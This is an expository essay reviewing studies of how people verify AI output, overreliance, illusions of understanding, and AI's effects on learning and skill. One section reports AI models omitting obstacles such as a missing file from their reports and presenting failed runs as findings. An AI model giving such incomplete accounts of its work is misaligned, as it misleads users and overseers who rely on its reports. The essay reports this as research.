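The long pause suggests that these people had doubts, but they took those doubts to the system that had made the mistake. There were only nine of them, and we can't tell from a pause what someone was thinking, though some participants described similar strategies afterward.

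Editing after pasting was associated with fewer accepted errors, so edits can be a useful sign of checking on average, even though they were misleading about Ben. But if a teacher graded students on edits, the students would soon edit more without necessarily checking more.

### Doubting, checking and catching the error

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people respond to an AI's false statements. They focus mainly on systems that people reasonably take to speak for an organization, such as an airline's chatbot. They distinguish skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance. They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding.

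Suppose a passenger follows a chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. The passenger may never have doubted the advice, may have had doubts but no time to look up the policy, or may have checked the policy and misread it. A warning might help in the first case, a link to the policy in the second and a clearer policy in the third. A researcher who records only that the passenger followed the advice can't tell which remedy is needed. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. Few of the 18 involve an organization's own chatbot in ordinary use.

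General warnings are easy to add but do little. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of it in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task.

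This fits the rule, because a general warning might raise someone's estimate of $e$ for every answer, but it doesn't help them choose which answers to check or make them better at checking. Doubt can also do harm if no successful check follows. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both wrong and right, and were slightly less accurate overall. People who knew more about chatbots and AI checked no more than others, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

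People would presumably check medical advice more carefully than opening hours, but according to Blanchard and colleagues, no study has tested this by varying the subject of the answers within one experiment.

A warning may not protect the organization either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts in several countries have penalized lawyers who submitted citations that an AI had made up. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations.

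Few checks are as clearly worthwhile as looking up a legal citation. If a lookup takes two minutes, finds 95% of invented cases and could prevent a loss of 100 hours, it saves time on average even when only one citation in 2,800 is false. These lawyers probably never thought of the citation as something that needed checking, since no sensible calculation could have justified skipping it.

### Confidence in AI at work

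In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe real tasks they had done with it. The participants gave 936 examples and reported thinking critically in 59% of them.

People reported critical thinking less often when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of reporting it were about half as high, after adjusting for other factors. For example, a worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking would have about a 43% chance with one more point of confidence. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, reported critical thinking more often.

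These are all self-reports: each participant judged the AI's ability, their own ability and whether they had thought critically. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort with less critical thinking. The researchers don't claim that confidence in AI causes people to think less. The effect could also run the other way, if people who look closely at an AI's output find mistakes and lose confidence in it.

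Even if people do check less because they trust the AI more, they may be right to. Checking is worth less when errors are rarer, so someone with good reason for confidence should check less. The survey didn't measure whether the AI's output was correct, so it can't show whose confidence was justified.

The reasons people gave for not thinking critically match different parts of the rule. Fifty-five said the task was trivial, so an error would do little harm. Forty-four lacked time, so any check would take time they needed for other things. Fifty-eight found the output hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject well enough, so they were unlikely to find an error. Eleven thought checking wasn't part of their job. One of them wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to another part of the team. That can be efficient if those colleagues know that nobody has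 checked the text yet.

A sales representative who used AI to meet a daily quota said, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job." Time spent checking the AI's output could make this person miss the quota. An error may mostly harm the employer, while a missed quota harms the employee, so a check can be worthwhile for the company but not for the person who would have to do it.

Among people who verified information, 114 described comparing it with outside sources, such as official guidelines or a web search, and only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited. Yazan and colleagues found a similar pattern in browser records, where the chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. Outside sources have the advantage that the AI didn't choose them, but someone who never opens a cited study won't find out if the AI misreported it.

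### When there is more to check than anyone can

AI can supply ideas much faster than a laboratory can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain as part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The survey also found substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

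Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. These time estimates are the scientists' own, and programmers in an earlier trial badly misjudged how much time AI had saved them. Two of the organizations behind the study develop AI, though that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate a bottleneck.

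Consider a laboratory that can test four hypotheses a month and used to think of four. With AI it thinks of ten, so its backlog grows by six a month even if all ten are good. The scientists now have to choose which ones to test. The same applies to checks. When there isn't time for every check that pays, it makes sense to start with those that save the most per hour, which means ranking them by

$$\frac{e \times d \times L}{c}$$

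In the farmland memo, looking up whether the study exists saves about 23 minutes for each minute spent, while reading it saves less than two. The student should do the lookup first, then read the study if there is time.

Physical experiments are especially hard to speed up. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports from the same study that AI isn't helping as much in the lab. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

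Scientists seem to direct some of their attention where it is needed. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. This looks more selective than the all-or-nothing checking in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. But the follow-ups included requests for clarification or revision as well as checks, and the messages can't show what scientists checked in the lab or in journals.

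### What the output leaves out

A person who checks each statement in an AI's report can still miss what the report leaves out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's two new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most of its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behavior. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

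Suppose the planning student gives an AI agent eight studies on growth limits and one of the files won't open. The agent summarizes the other seven and doesn't mention the problem. Every sentence in the summary may be true and every citation real, so the student could spend an hour verifying them and still wrongly tell the county board that the findings come from all eight studies.

A better check starts from the task instead of the text. The student can list the eight studies and tick off each one that contributes to the summary, which takes a minute or two. For a data analysis, the equivalent is to compare the number of rows in the original file with the number the AI used. In Epoch AI's tests, a model presented failed runs as a finding. Counting the runs that returned no answer would have exposed the problem much sooner than reading its conclusions closely.

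This works because the student knows what should be there. It is much harder to find out whether the AI has missed a ninth study that contradicts the other eight, since the student would have to search the literature. The student can also ask the agent what it couldn't do, which takes seconds and may well reveal the missing file. But an answer of "nothing" is weak evidence, because the agent has already left the problem out of its report.

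### A proof that a computer checked

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the checking. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that on October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. Trying all the choices takes up to $2^n$ attempts. Faster methods exist, but according to the hypothesis, any method needs at least about $2^{an}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number $a$ above zero.

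A method that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps is enough to refute this, where $o(n)$ stands for an exponent that grows so much more slowly than $n$ that it eventually falls below $an$, however small $a$ is. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the same month.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The program checks even the steps that a human reader of a long proof may skip because they look obvious or the reader is tired. It is almost certain to catch any error of logic, and running it takes almost none of a reader's time. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a valid proof of the wrong statement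 would also pass. This usually takes much less work than checking the proof, since the statement is far shorter.

According to Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean proof had already established that the hypothesis was false, but a simpler proof lets more people see which idea makes the method work and which parts of the original argument are unnecessary.

A computer scientist could act on the result before understanding it. Many earlier theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem has no fast solution." Those theorems are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard, because the hypothesis is false. Anyone who trusts the Lean check can draw that conclusion without reading the proof. But they would have to understand how the new method works to find out whether it also solves one of those other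 problems quickly.

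## Feeling that one understands, and understanding

A computer scientist who relies on the machine-checked refutation without reading it knows there is something left to understand. People often don't realize that they have more to understand. The planning student who reads a clear AI explanation of why growth limits raise house prices may feel that they understand it, and discover otherwise only when a board member asks a question.

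Discussions of how AI affects learning often conflate three claims: that people misjudge how much they have learned, that they learn less than they would without AI, and that they lose ability they already had. Suppose a student would score 40% on a test about housing markets today, 70% after a week of study without AI, and 55% after a week of study with it. After the week with AI, the student expects to score 80%.

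| Claim | What to compare | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The student misjudges what they learned | The score they expect and the score they get | 80% and 55% |
| The student learned less | Their score after studying with AI and after studying without it | 55% and 70% |
| The student lost ability | Their score now and their score before | 55% and 40%, so no loss |

This student learned less than they could have and misjudged what they learned, but has lost nothing. Someone else might learn just as little from a chatbot and be aware of that.

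The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can show that someone misjudges what they learned by comparing the person's own estimate with their test score. To show that AI caused the error, they also need a comparison group that learned without AI, because people overestimated their understanding long before chatbots existed.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand ordinary objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Then they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required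 knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain how something works in more detail than one really can. The illusion seems to be particularly strong for mechanisms, because people overestimated themselves less on facts such as national capitals, on the plots of films and on procedures such as cooking pasta. This difference suggests that the lower second ratings weren't just people marking themselves down after a hard exercise.

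Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts, and in people's views on the effects of proposed policies. In one study that Gaviria and Corredor cite, people with degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. If that holds for planners, they may be most overconfident about the subjects they advise on.

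Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who can't connect a phone to a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. The planning student can put the claim that growth limits raise prices in a memo and draw a recommendation from it, and being able to use the claim this way can feel like knowing why it is true.

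*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) offers another possible cause. People may count as their own knowledge whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, the illusion should grow as answers become easier to get, though the essay presents no experiment that tests this prediction.

Careful thinking seems to reduce the illusion of understanding. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the puzzles with tempting wrong answers that Shaw and Nave used, overestimated their understanding of commercial products less. Gaviria and Corredor had 255 students rate their understanding of historical events. They tried to enlarge the illusion by making some students do this under time pressure while remembering patterns and syllables. The other students had less distraction and no time pressure. The added pressure and distraction had no direct effect on the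 illusion, so they are probably not its main cause.

In these experiments, writing the explanation exposed the gap. A chatbot makes it easy to skip the writing because it has already produced the explanation, usually in fluent prose, which is a misleading sign of understanding. The student can read the whole argument from scarce land to higher prices, agree with every step, and never find out which steps they could have supplied themselves.

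### Illusions of understanding in science

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that a whole field can overestimate its understanding in a similar way. It describes four roles that scientists hope AI will play. An Oracle reads and summarizes the literature and suggests hypotheses. A Surrogate supplies data that would be hard to collect, for example by simulating people who answer a survey. A Quant analyzes datasets too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter helps to judge papers and grant proposals. These tools appeal to scientists because they seem able to overcome human limits such as fatigue, slow reading and bias. Messeri and Crockett argue that trusting them for this reason makes scientists vulnerable to three illusions.

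One illusion of understanding is the illusion of explanatory depth. A planning researcher whose AI model predicts house prices accurately may feel that they understand house prices, even though the model is too complex for anyone to say why it works.

In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. For example, researchers who replace county residents with simulated ones can test hundreds of ideas about how residents would answer a questionnaire, but they may stop asking what happens when residents argue at a public meeting.

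Scientists under the illusion of objectivity believe that an AI has no point of view, or that it can represent every point of view, when it reflects its training data and developers. The simulated residents may sound like people who write a lot online, and few of those people may be farmworkers.

One researcher with these illusions does limited harm if colleagues work differently and notice. Messeri and Crockett worry most about a whole field adopting the same tools. Researchers then lose sight of the questions the tools can't handle, and mistakes are harder to spot because nobody is using another method. They fear a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

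They draw on psychology and the study of science, but don't show that scientists who use AI understand less, and they don't say that scientists should never use it. They argue that better models won't solve the problem, because the illusions come from misplaced trust as well as from errors. This is convincing for exploratory breadth, since even a perfect simulation of a questionnaire can't reveal anything about a public meeting. It is less convincing for explanatory depth, because a better model might explain itself well enough to give people real understanding.

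Scientists have always relied on things they don't understand, such as a colleague's statistics, but the colleague understands them and can explain them when something looks wrong. If nobody understands an AI's analysis, there is no one to ask. People can sometimes gain that understanding afterward, as they did with the simpler proofs about 3-SAT. But mathematicians value simpler proofs highly, and researchers in a field that rewards only results may not make the effort.

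*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* (2026) accepts that some illusions are unavoidable in science. Scientists can avoid others by thinking carefully and using precise language, but the commentary warns that they give up this work when they hand their thinking to AI.

### How much students thought they had understood

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how well people felt they understood something with how well they answered a question about it. The 85 participants, mostly students at European universities, each spent six to eight minutes learning about an academic concept with a chatbot, and 10 to 15 minutes using one to solve a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open-ended question, which a researcher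 graded by a fixed marking scheme.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the chatbot:

- The standard version gave a full answer, as most chatbots do.
- The self-explanation version asked people to explain its answer back in their own words, and corrected them.
- The contrastive version presented counterarguments and plausible wrong answers for people to respond to.
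- The guided-hint version led people through the problem in steps and held back the solution until they had tried.

People with the standard version rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but they scored the lowest of the four groups on both tasks, with 1.90 out of 3 on the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. People with the self-explanation version rated their understanding of the concept lower, at 4.32, but scored higher on it, at 2.36.

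If we put the concept ratings and grades on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard group rated its understanding at 91 and scored 63, while the self-explanation group rated its understanding at 83 and scored 79. The gap was 28 points in the standard group and 4 in the self-explanation group. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a person who gives themselves 5 out of 5 may mean "I followed that" and not "I would get full marks". The smaller gap also comes more from higher scores than from lower ratings.

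The evidence for each redesigned version is limited. The table compares the grades for each one with those for the standard version. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and the p-values are adjusted for multiple comparisons.

| Version | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.74 (p = 0.073) | 0.70 (p = 0.097) |
| Contrastive | 0.32 (p = 0.970) | 0.74 (p = 0.080) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 (p = 0.254) | 1.14 (p = 0.002) |

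Only the guided hints on the puzzle made a statistically significant difference. With about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed useful effects. All six differences favor the redesigned versions, which is encouraging, but all six are comparisons with the same standard group. If that group happened to include weaker students, every other version would look better by comparison.

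The standard chatbot also gave longer answers, and only the redesigned versions offered summaries and quizzes, so shorter answers or a quiz might have helped as much as the explaining and hinting. People skipped much of the extra work when they could. With the contrastive version, they answered about 0.8 of the roughly 2.5 quizzes they got per task.

All four groups used AI. The standard group had an ordinary chatbot, although Eleftheriou and colleagues say at one point that this group shows how hard it is to learn "without AI support". Students who had spent eight minutes with a textbook might have been just as overconfident. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people can feel they understand something after using a chatbot and still do poorly on a question about it, but not that chatbots cause more of this than other ways of learning.

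Schools that ask students whether they like an AI tutor face the same problem. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) scored conversations on whether students used the AI in ways meant to help them learn, such as asking for reasons instead of solutions. In a dataset where students had rated each reply, their satisfaction was unrelated to these scores. The scores aren't a test of learning either, but satisfaction is a poor substitute for one.

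### Ten minutes with AI, then none

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on 1,222 American adults recruited online, with a comparison group that never had AI. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, and in the third they answered reading comprehension questions from practice material for a college admission test. Half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, it was already loaded with each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". After about 10 minutes the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do without it. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

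| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved fewer problems when working alone, and the difference was statistically significant each time. They also skipped more problems, although the difference in the second experiment (p = 0.239) could be due to chance.

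The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without the chatbot and only 6 of the 191 with it. If, in the extreme case, everyone they excluded would have solved none of the final problems, both groups would have solved about 55%. The whole gap could therefore come from who was left in the sample.

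Liu and colleagues recognized the problem and fixed it in the second experiment by giving everyone a short test without AI before treating the groups differently. They excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6. A 6-point gap means about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people who had used AI. The effect is small, but the session was very short.

Part of the gap comes from people giving up. On the problems that people in the second experiment attempted, those who had used AI were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 83% for the others. Skipping a fraction problem in an online study with flat pay may not be a good guide to how someone would persist with a thesis. Losing a useful tool without warning is also annoying. The comparison group lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they lost less.

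The way people used AI seems to matter, as far as we can tell from their own reports in the second experiment.

| How people used the chatbot | Share of AI group | Solved alone afterward | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had AI (77%), and much better than those who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who left it alone solved 89%, well above those who never had it, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups did about equally well on the test beforehand, but three easy problems can't show small differences between people.

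The most likely explanation for the lower scores is that people who copied answers missed the practice the others got from working through 11 problems and seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The scores are evidence that those who copied learned less, and perhaps that they lost patience. They don't support the paper's stronger language about AI eroding people's abilities, which the researchers present partly as a risk of longer use. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

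### Programmers learning something new

The participants in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) had more reason to learn. They were 52 programmers who used the language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but were told to work as fast as possible.

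Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it, though the paper's difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect was about 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, which could be chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished the second task, but four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

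The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, so they had practiced this skill. They would also need it to check an AI's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
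| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and finished a few minutes sooner. Those who kept asking AI to fix their errors were the slowest and learned the least. Each row covers only two to seven people, and the 86% comes from two, so one strong programmer could change an average a good deal. Stronger programmers may also simply ask better questions.

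The programmers without AI also said they had learned more, so the two groups' impressions of their learning differed in the right direction. The students with the standard chatbot, by contrast, gave themselves high ratings and got the lowest grades. Perhaps people notice more easily that they haven't learned something after pasting in code than after reading a good explanation, but this is a guess, since the two studies asked different questions. The programmers' results do show that people can learn less from using AI and be at least partly aware of it.

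### A course tutor that few students used

These experiments lasted about an hour at most, but a trial at the University of Maryland lasted a semester. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (2026), by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on 2,379 undergraduates in courses from science to the humanities in the fall of 2025. The researchers put 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, and randomly chose which of them would add an AI study assistant to their course websites. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

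Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker (p < 0.10). Students with access also participated 0.90 standard deviations less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college.

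Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that these effects are real. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those had just one session. If the assistant affected only the people who used it, then

$$\text{average effect on all students} = \text{share who used it} \times \text{average effect on users}$$

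For scores to drop by 0.29 standard deviations across all students, users would have to lose an average of $0.29 / 0.15 \approx 1.9$ standard deviations. That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, in many cases after a single session. For participation, the loss would have to be around six standard deviations, which is practically impossible.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. Some of them might have concluded from the existence of an official AI tool that using ChatGPT for coursework was fine. Instructors who received the tool might have assigned fewer online activities, which would lower participation for every student in their sections. The published results don't establish either explanation.

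Chance could also explain the result, because the trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and some instructors grade more strictly or set more quizzes than others. Suppose instructors' average grades typically differ from the norm for their course by 0.4 standard deviations. Randomly dividing 30 instructors into two equal groups would then commonly leave the groups about 0.15 apart before anyone used the assistant. A difference of 0.29 would still be unusual, but far from extraordinary.

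Calling the assistant a "tutor" also overstates what it did. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students toward an answer at the end of the semester. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. The trial gives good reason to doubt that adding an optional chatbot to a course website will raise grades, but it is weak evidence that using one lowers them and very little evidence about tutoring.

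The use was typical, though. Kobler and colleagues analyzed 500 conversations with AI tools in four courses and found that students mostly used the tools to get answers, even when teachers had designed the chatbots to ask guiding questions. Where a tool was optional, students concentrated their use before exams, with 59% of a semester's interactions in a single exam week. Where it was part of the course, they often pasted in assignment questions word for word.

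Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a tool that got much more use. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a math practice website with an AI tutor that talks students through problems. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end math test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. The organization that commissioned the study equates this with about three extra months of learning.

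This study wasn't an experiment, and students who practice more may be more motivated and do better anyway. Use of the tools also differed between the two studies. At the middle schools, teachers chose which problems to assign to which students, so using the tutor was often part of the work, whereas students at Maryland had to think to open the assistant, and most never did. The studies also differ in the students' age, the subject, the tool and the research method, so they don't really contradict each other.

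### The wider evidence

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Stanford's AI Hub for Education counts 52 papers that estimate the effects of AI in education by randomized trials or similar methods, up from 20 in its March 2026 review eight months earlier. Most of the growth is in studies of AI that students use themselves, rather than AI for teachers. Only five of the new student studies took place in American schools, though the March review had none. The Hub says that its findings can guide school leaders but shouldn't be treated as true of American schools in general. The growth is impressive, but the 52 papers are spread across many ages, subjects and tools, so there may be only one or two on whatever a particular school wants to do.

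An often-cited experiment shows why an overall average would be of limited use. Bastani and colleagues (2025) let high school students practice math with GPT-4. According to a summary by Liu, Christian and colleagues, students with ordinary access later did worse without it, while a version with built-in teaching safeguards avoided part of the harm. The results depended on how the same underlying model responded to requests for help.

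Similarly, in several of the other studies, people who got hints or explanations tended to do better on their own than people who got finished answers. The fraction solvers and the programmers chose how to use AI, so differences between the people may explain their results. The high school students and Eleftheriou and colleagues' participants didn't choose which version they got, so those two experiments are better evidence that the design itself helps. But the safeguards in the high school experiment only reduced a harm, and a tool that does less harm than ordinary ChatGPT may still be no better than practicing without AI.

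### Losing a skill one already had

None of these experiments shows that AI takes away ability people already have. The programmers had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. In the second fractions experiment, people who used AI mainly for answers did 11 percentage points worse on the final problems than on the easy test at the start, while people without AI stayed about the same. But the problems were different, and adults who have known fractions since school are unlikely to forget them in ten minutes. More likely, they were out of practice or didn't try as hard.

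To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to measure the skill, have some people use AI for months while others work without it, and then test both groups unaided. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues that comes closer, because the doctors in it already had the skill and used AI in their regular work. But the study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period might explain a decline.

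Companies have enormous amounts of data on AI use, but these data mostly show what people do with AI, not what they could do alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that existing measurements can't determine whether AI erodes skill development across the population. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

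Usage records alone can mislead. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) looked for signs of AI in the practice records of competitive programmers, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among recent entrants who reached a major student contest where AI is banned, those whose practice had shifted further in this direction tended to perform better without AI. Yao thinks selection explains this result, because contestants first had to qualify, and people who had let AI replace their practice would mostly have failed to do so. The result therefore doesn't mean that practicing with AI made the contestants better. People who are improving would also solve more problems on the first attempt, whether or not they used AI.

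People can reasonably accept losing a skill they use only to produce a result, if AI can produce that result whenever they need it. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. Accepting the loss is less reasonable when they also need the skill to check the AI's work, as a programmer does to find errors, or to learn something harder, as a child needs fractions to learn algebra.

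An experienced planner who delegates summaries of housing studies to AI could lose the ability to write them or to notice when one is wrong. The planner probably won't feel this happening, since the summaries will keep arriving on time. The planner would get some warning by writing one without AI every few months and comparing the time it takes and the supervisor's corrections with those from earlier years.

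## Teaching, tools and assessment that aim to improve judgment

A planner who occasionally writes a summary without AI can notice that a skill is fading, but this doesn't help them judge the next AI answer. Designers have tried to help by making people think before they see an answer, or by changing how the answer looks. Teachers have tried workshops, tutoring and feedback, and some now assess how students used AI as well as what they handed in.

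Many trials of these methods measure overreliance, which also falls when people become more suspicious of everything an AI tells them. A better sign that people have improved at telling right answers from wrong ones is a wider gap between how often they follow each.

### Thinking before the answer appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can go on. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way because many wrong diagnoses come from settling on an explanation too early rather than from a lack of knowledge.

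Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 American adults pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

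Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others could see the suggestion only after choosing for themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row follows from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
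| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design were right about three times as often as those who saw the suggestion immediately, though still much less often than people without AI. Their overall accuracy was no better. They seem to have rejected slightly more good advice, but the 5-point drop could be due to chance.

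By a rough calculation, the forcing designs helped people tell good AI advice from bad. If the designs had only made people ignore the AI on a random 46% of meals, and they had done as well on those as people without AI, they would still have been right on 27% of the meals the AI got wrong, but on only 57% of those it got right, instead of 67%.

Whether forcing raises overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. A 19-point gain when the AI is wrong and a 5-point loss when it is right cancel out if the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would lower their accuracy by almost four points.

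These figures combine the three designs, so they don't show that answering first works better than waiting. Answering first had mixed effects in an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed. But it also gives people a record of their own thinking. If the planning student writes down an estimate of job losses before asking a chatbot, the student will know later which ideas came from the chatbot.

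Few people want to draft a whole report before asking AI for one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead asked people about the AI's plan, the list of steps it proposes to follow. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both exercises, and some did neither.

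The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the exercises seemed to add nothing and may have done harm. The farmland memo suggests why assumptions are worth asking about. An AI's plan to compare farmland loss in the neighboring counties before and after they adopted growth limits depends on nothing else important having changed that year. A student who has to state this assumption has a good chance of remembering the recession.

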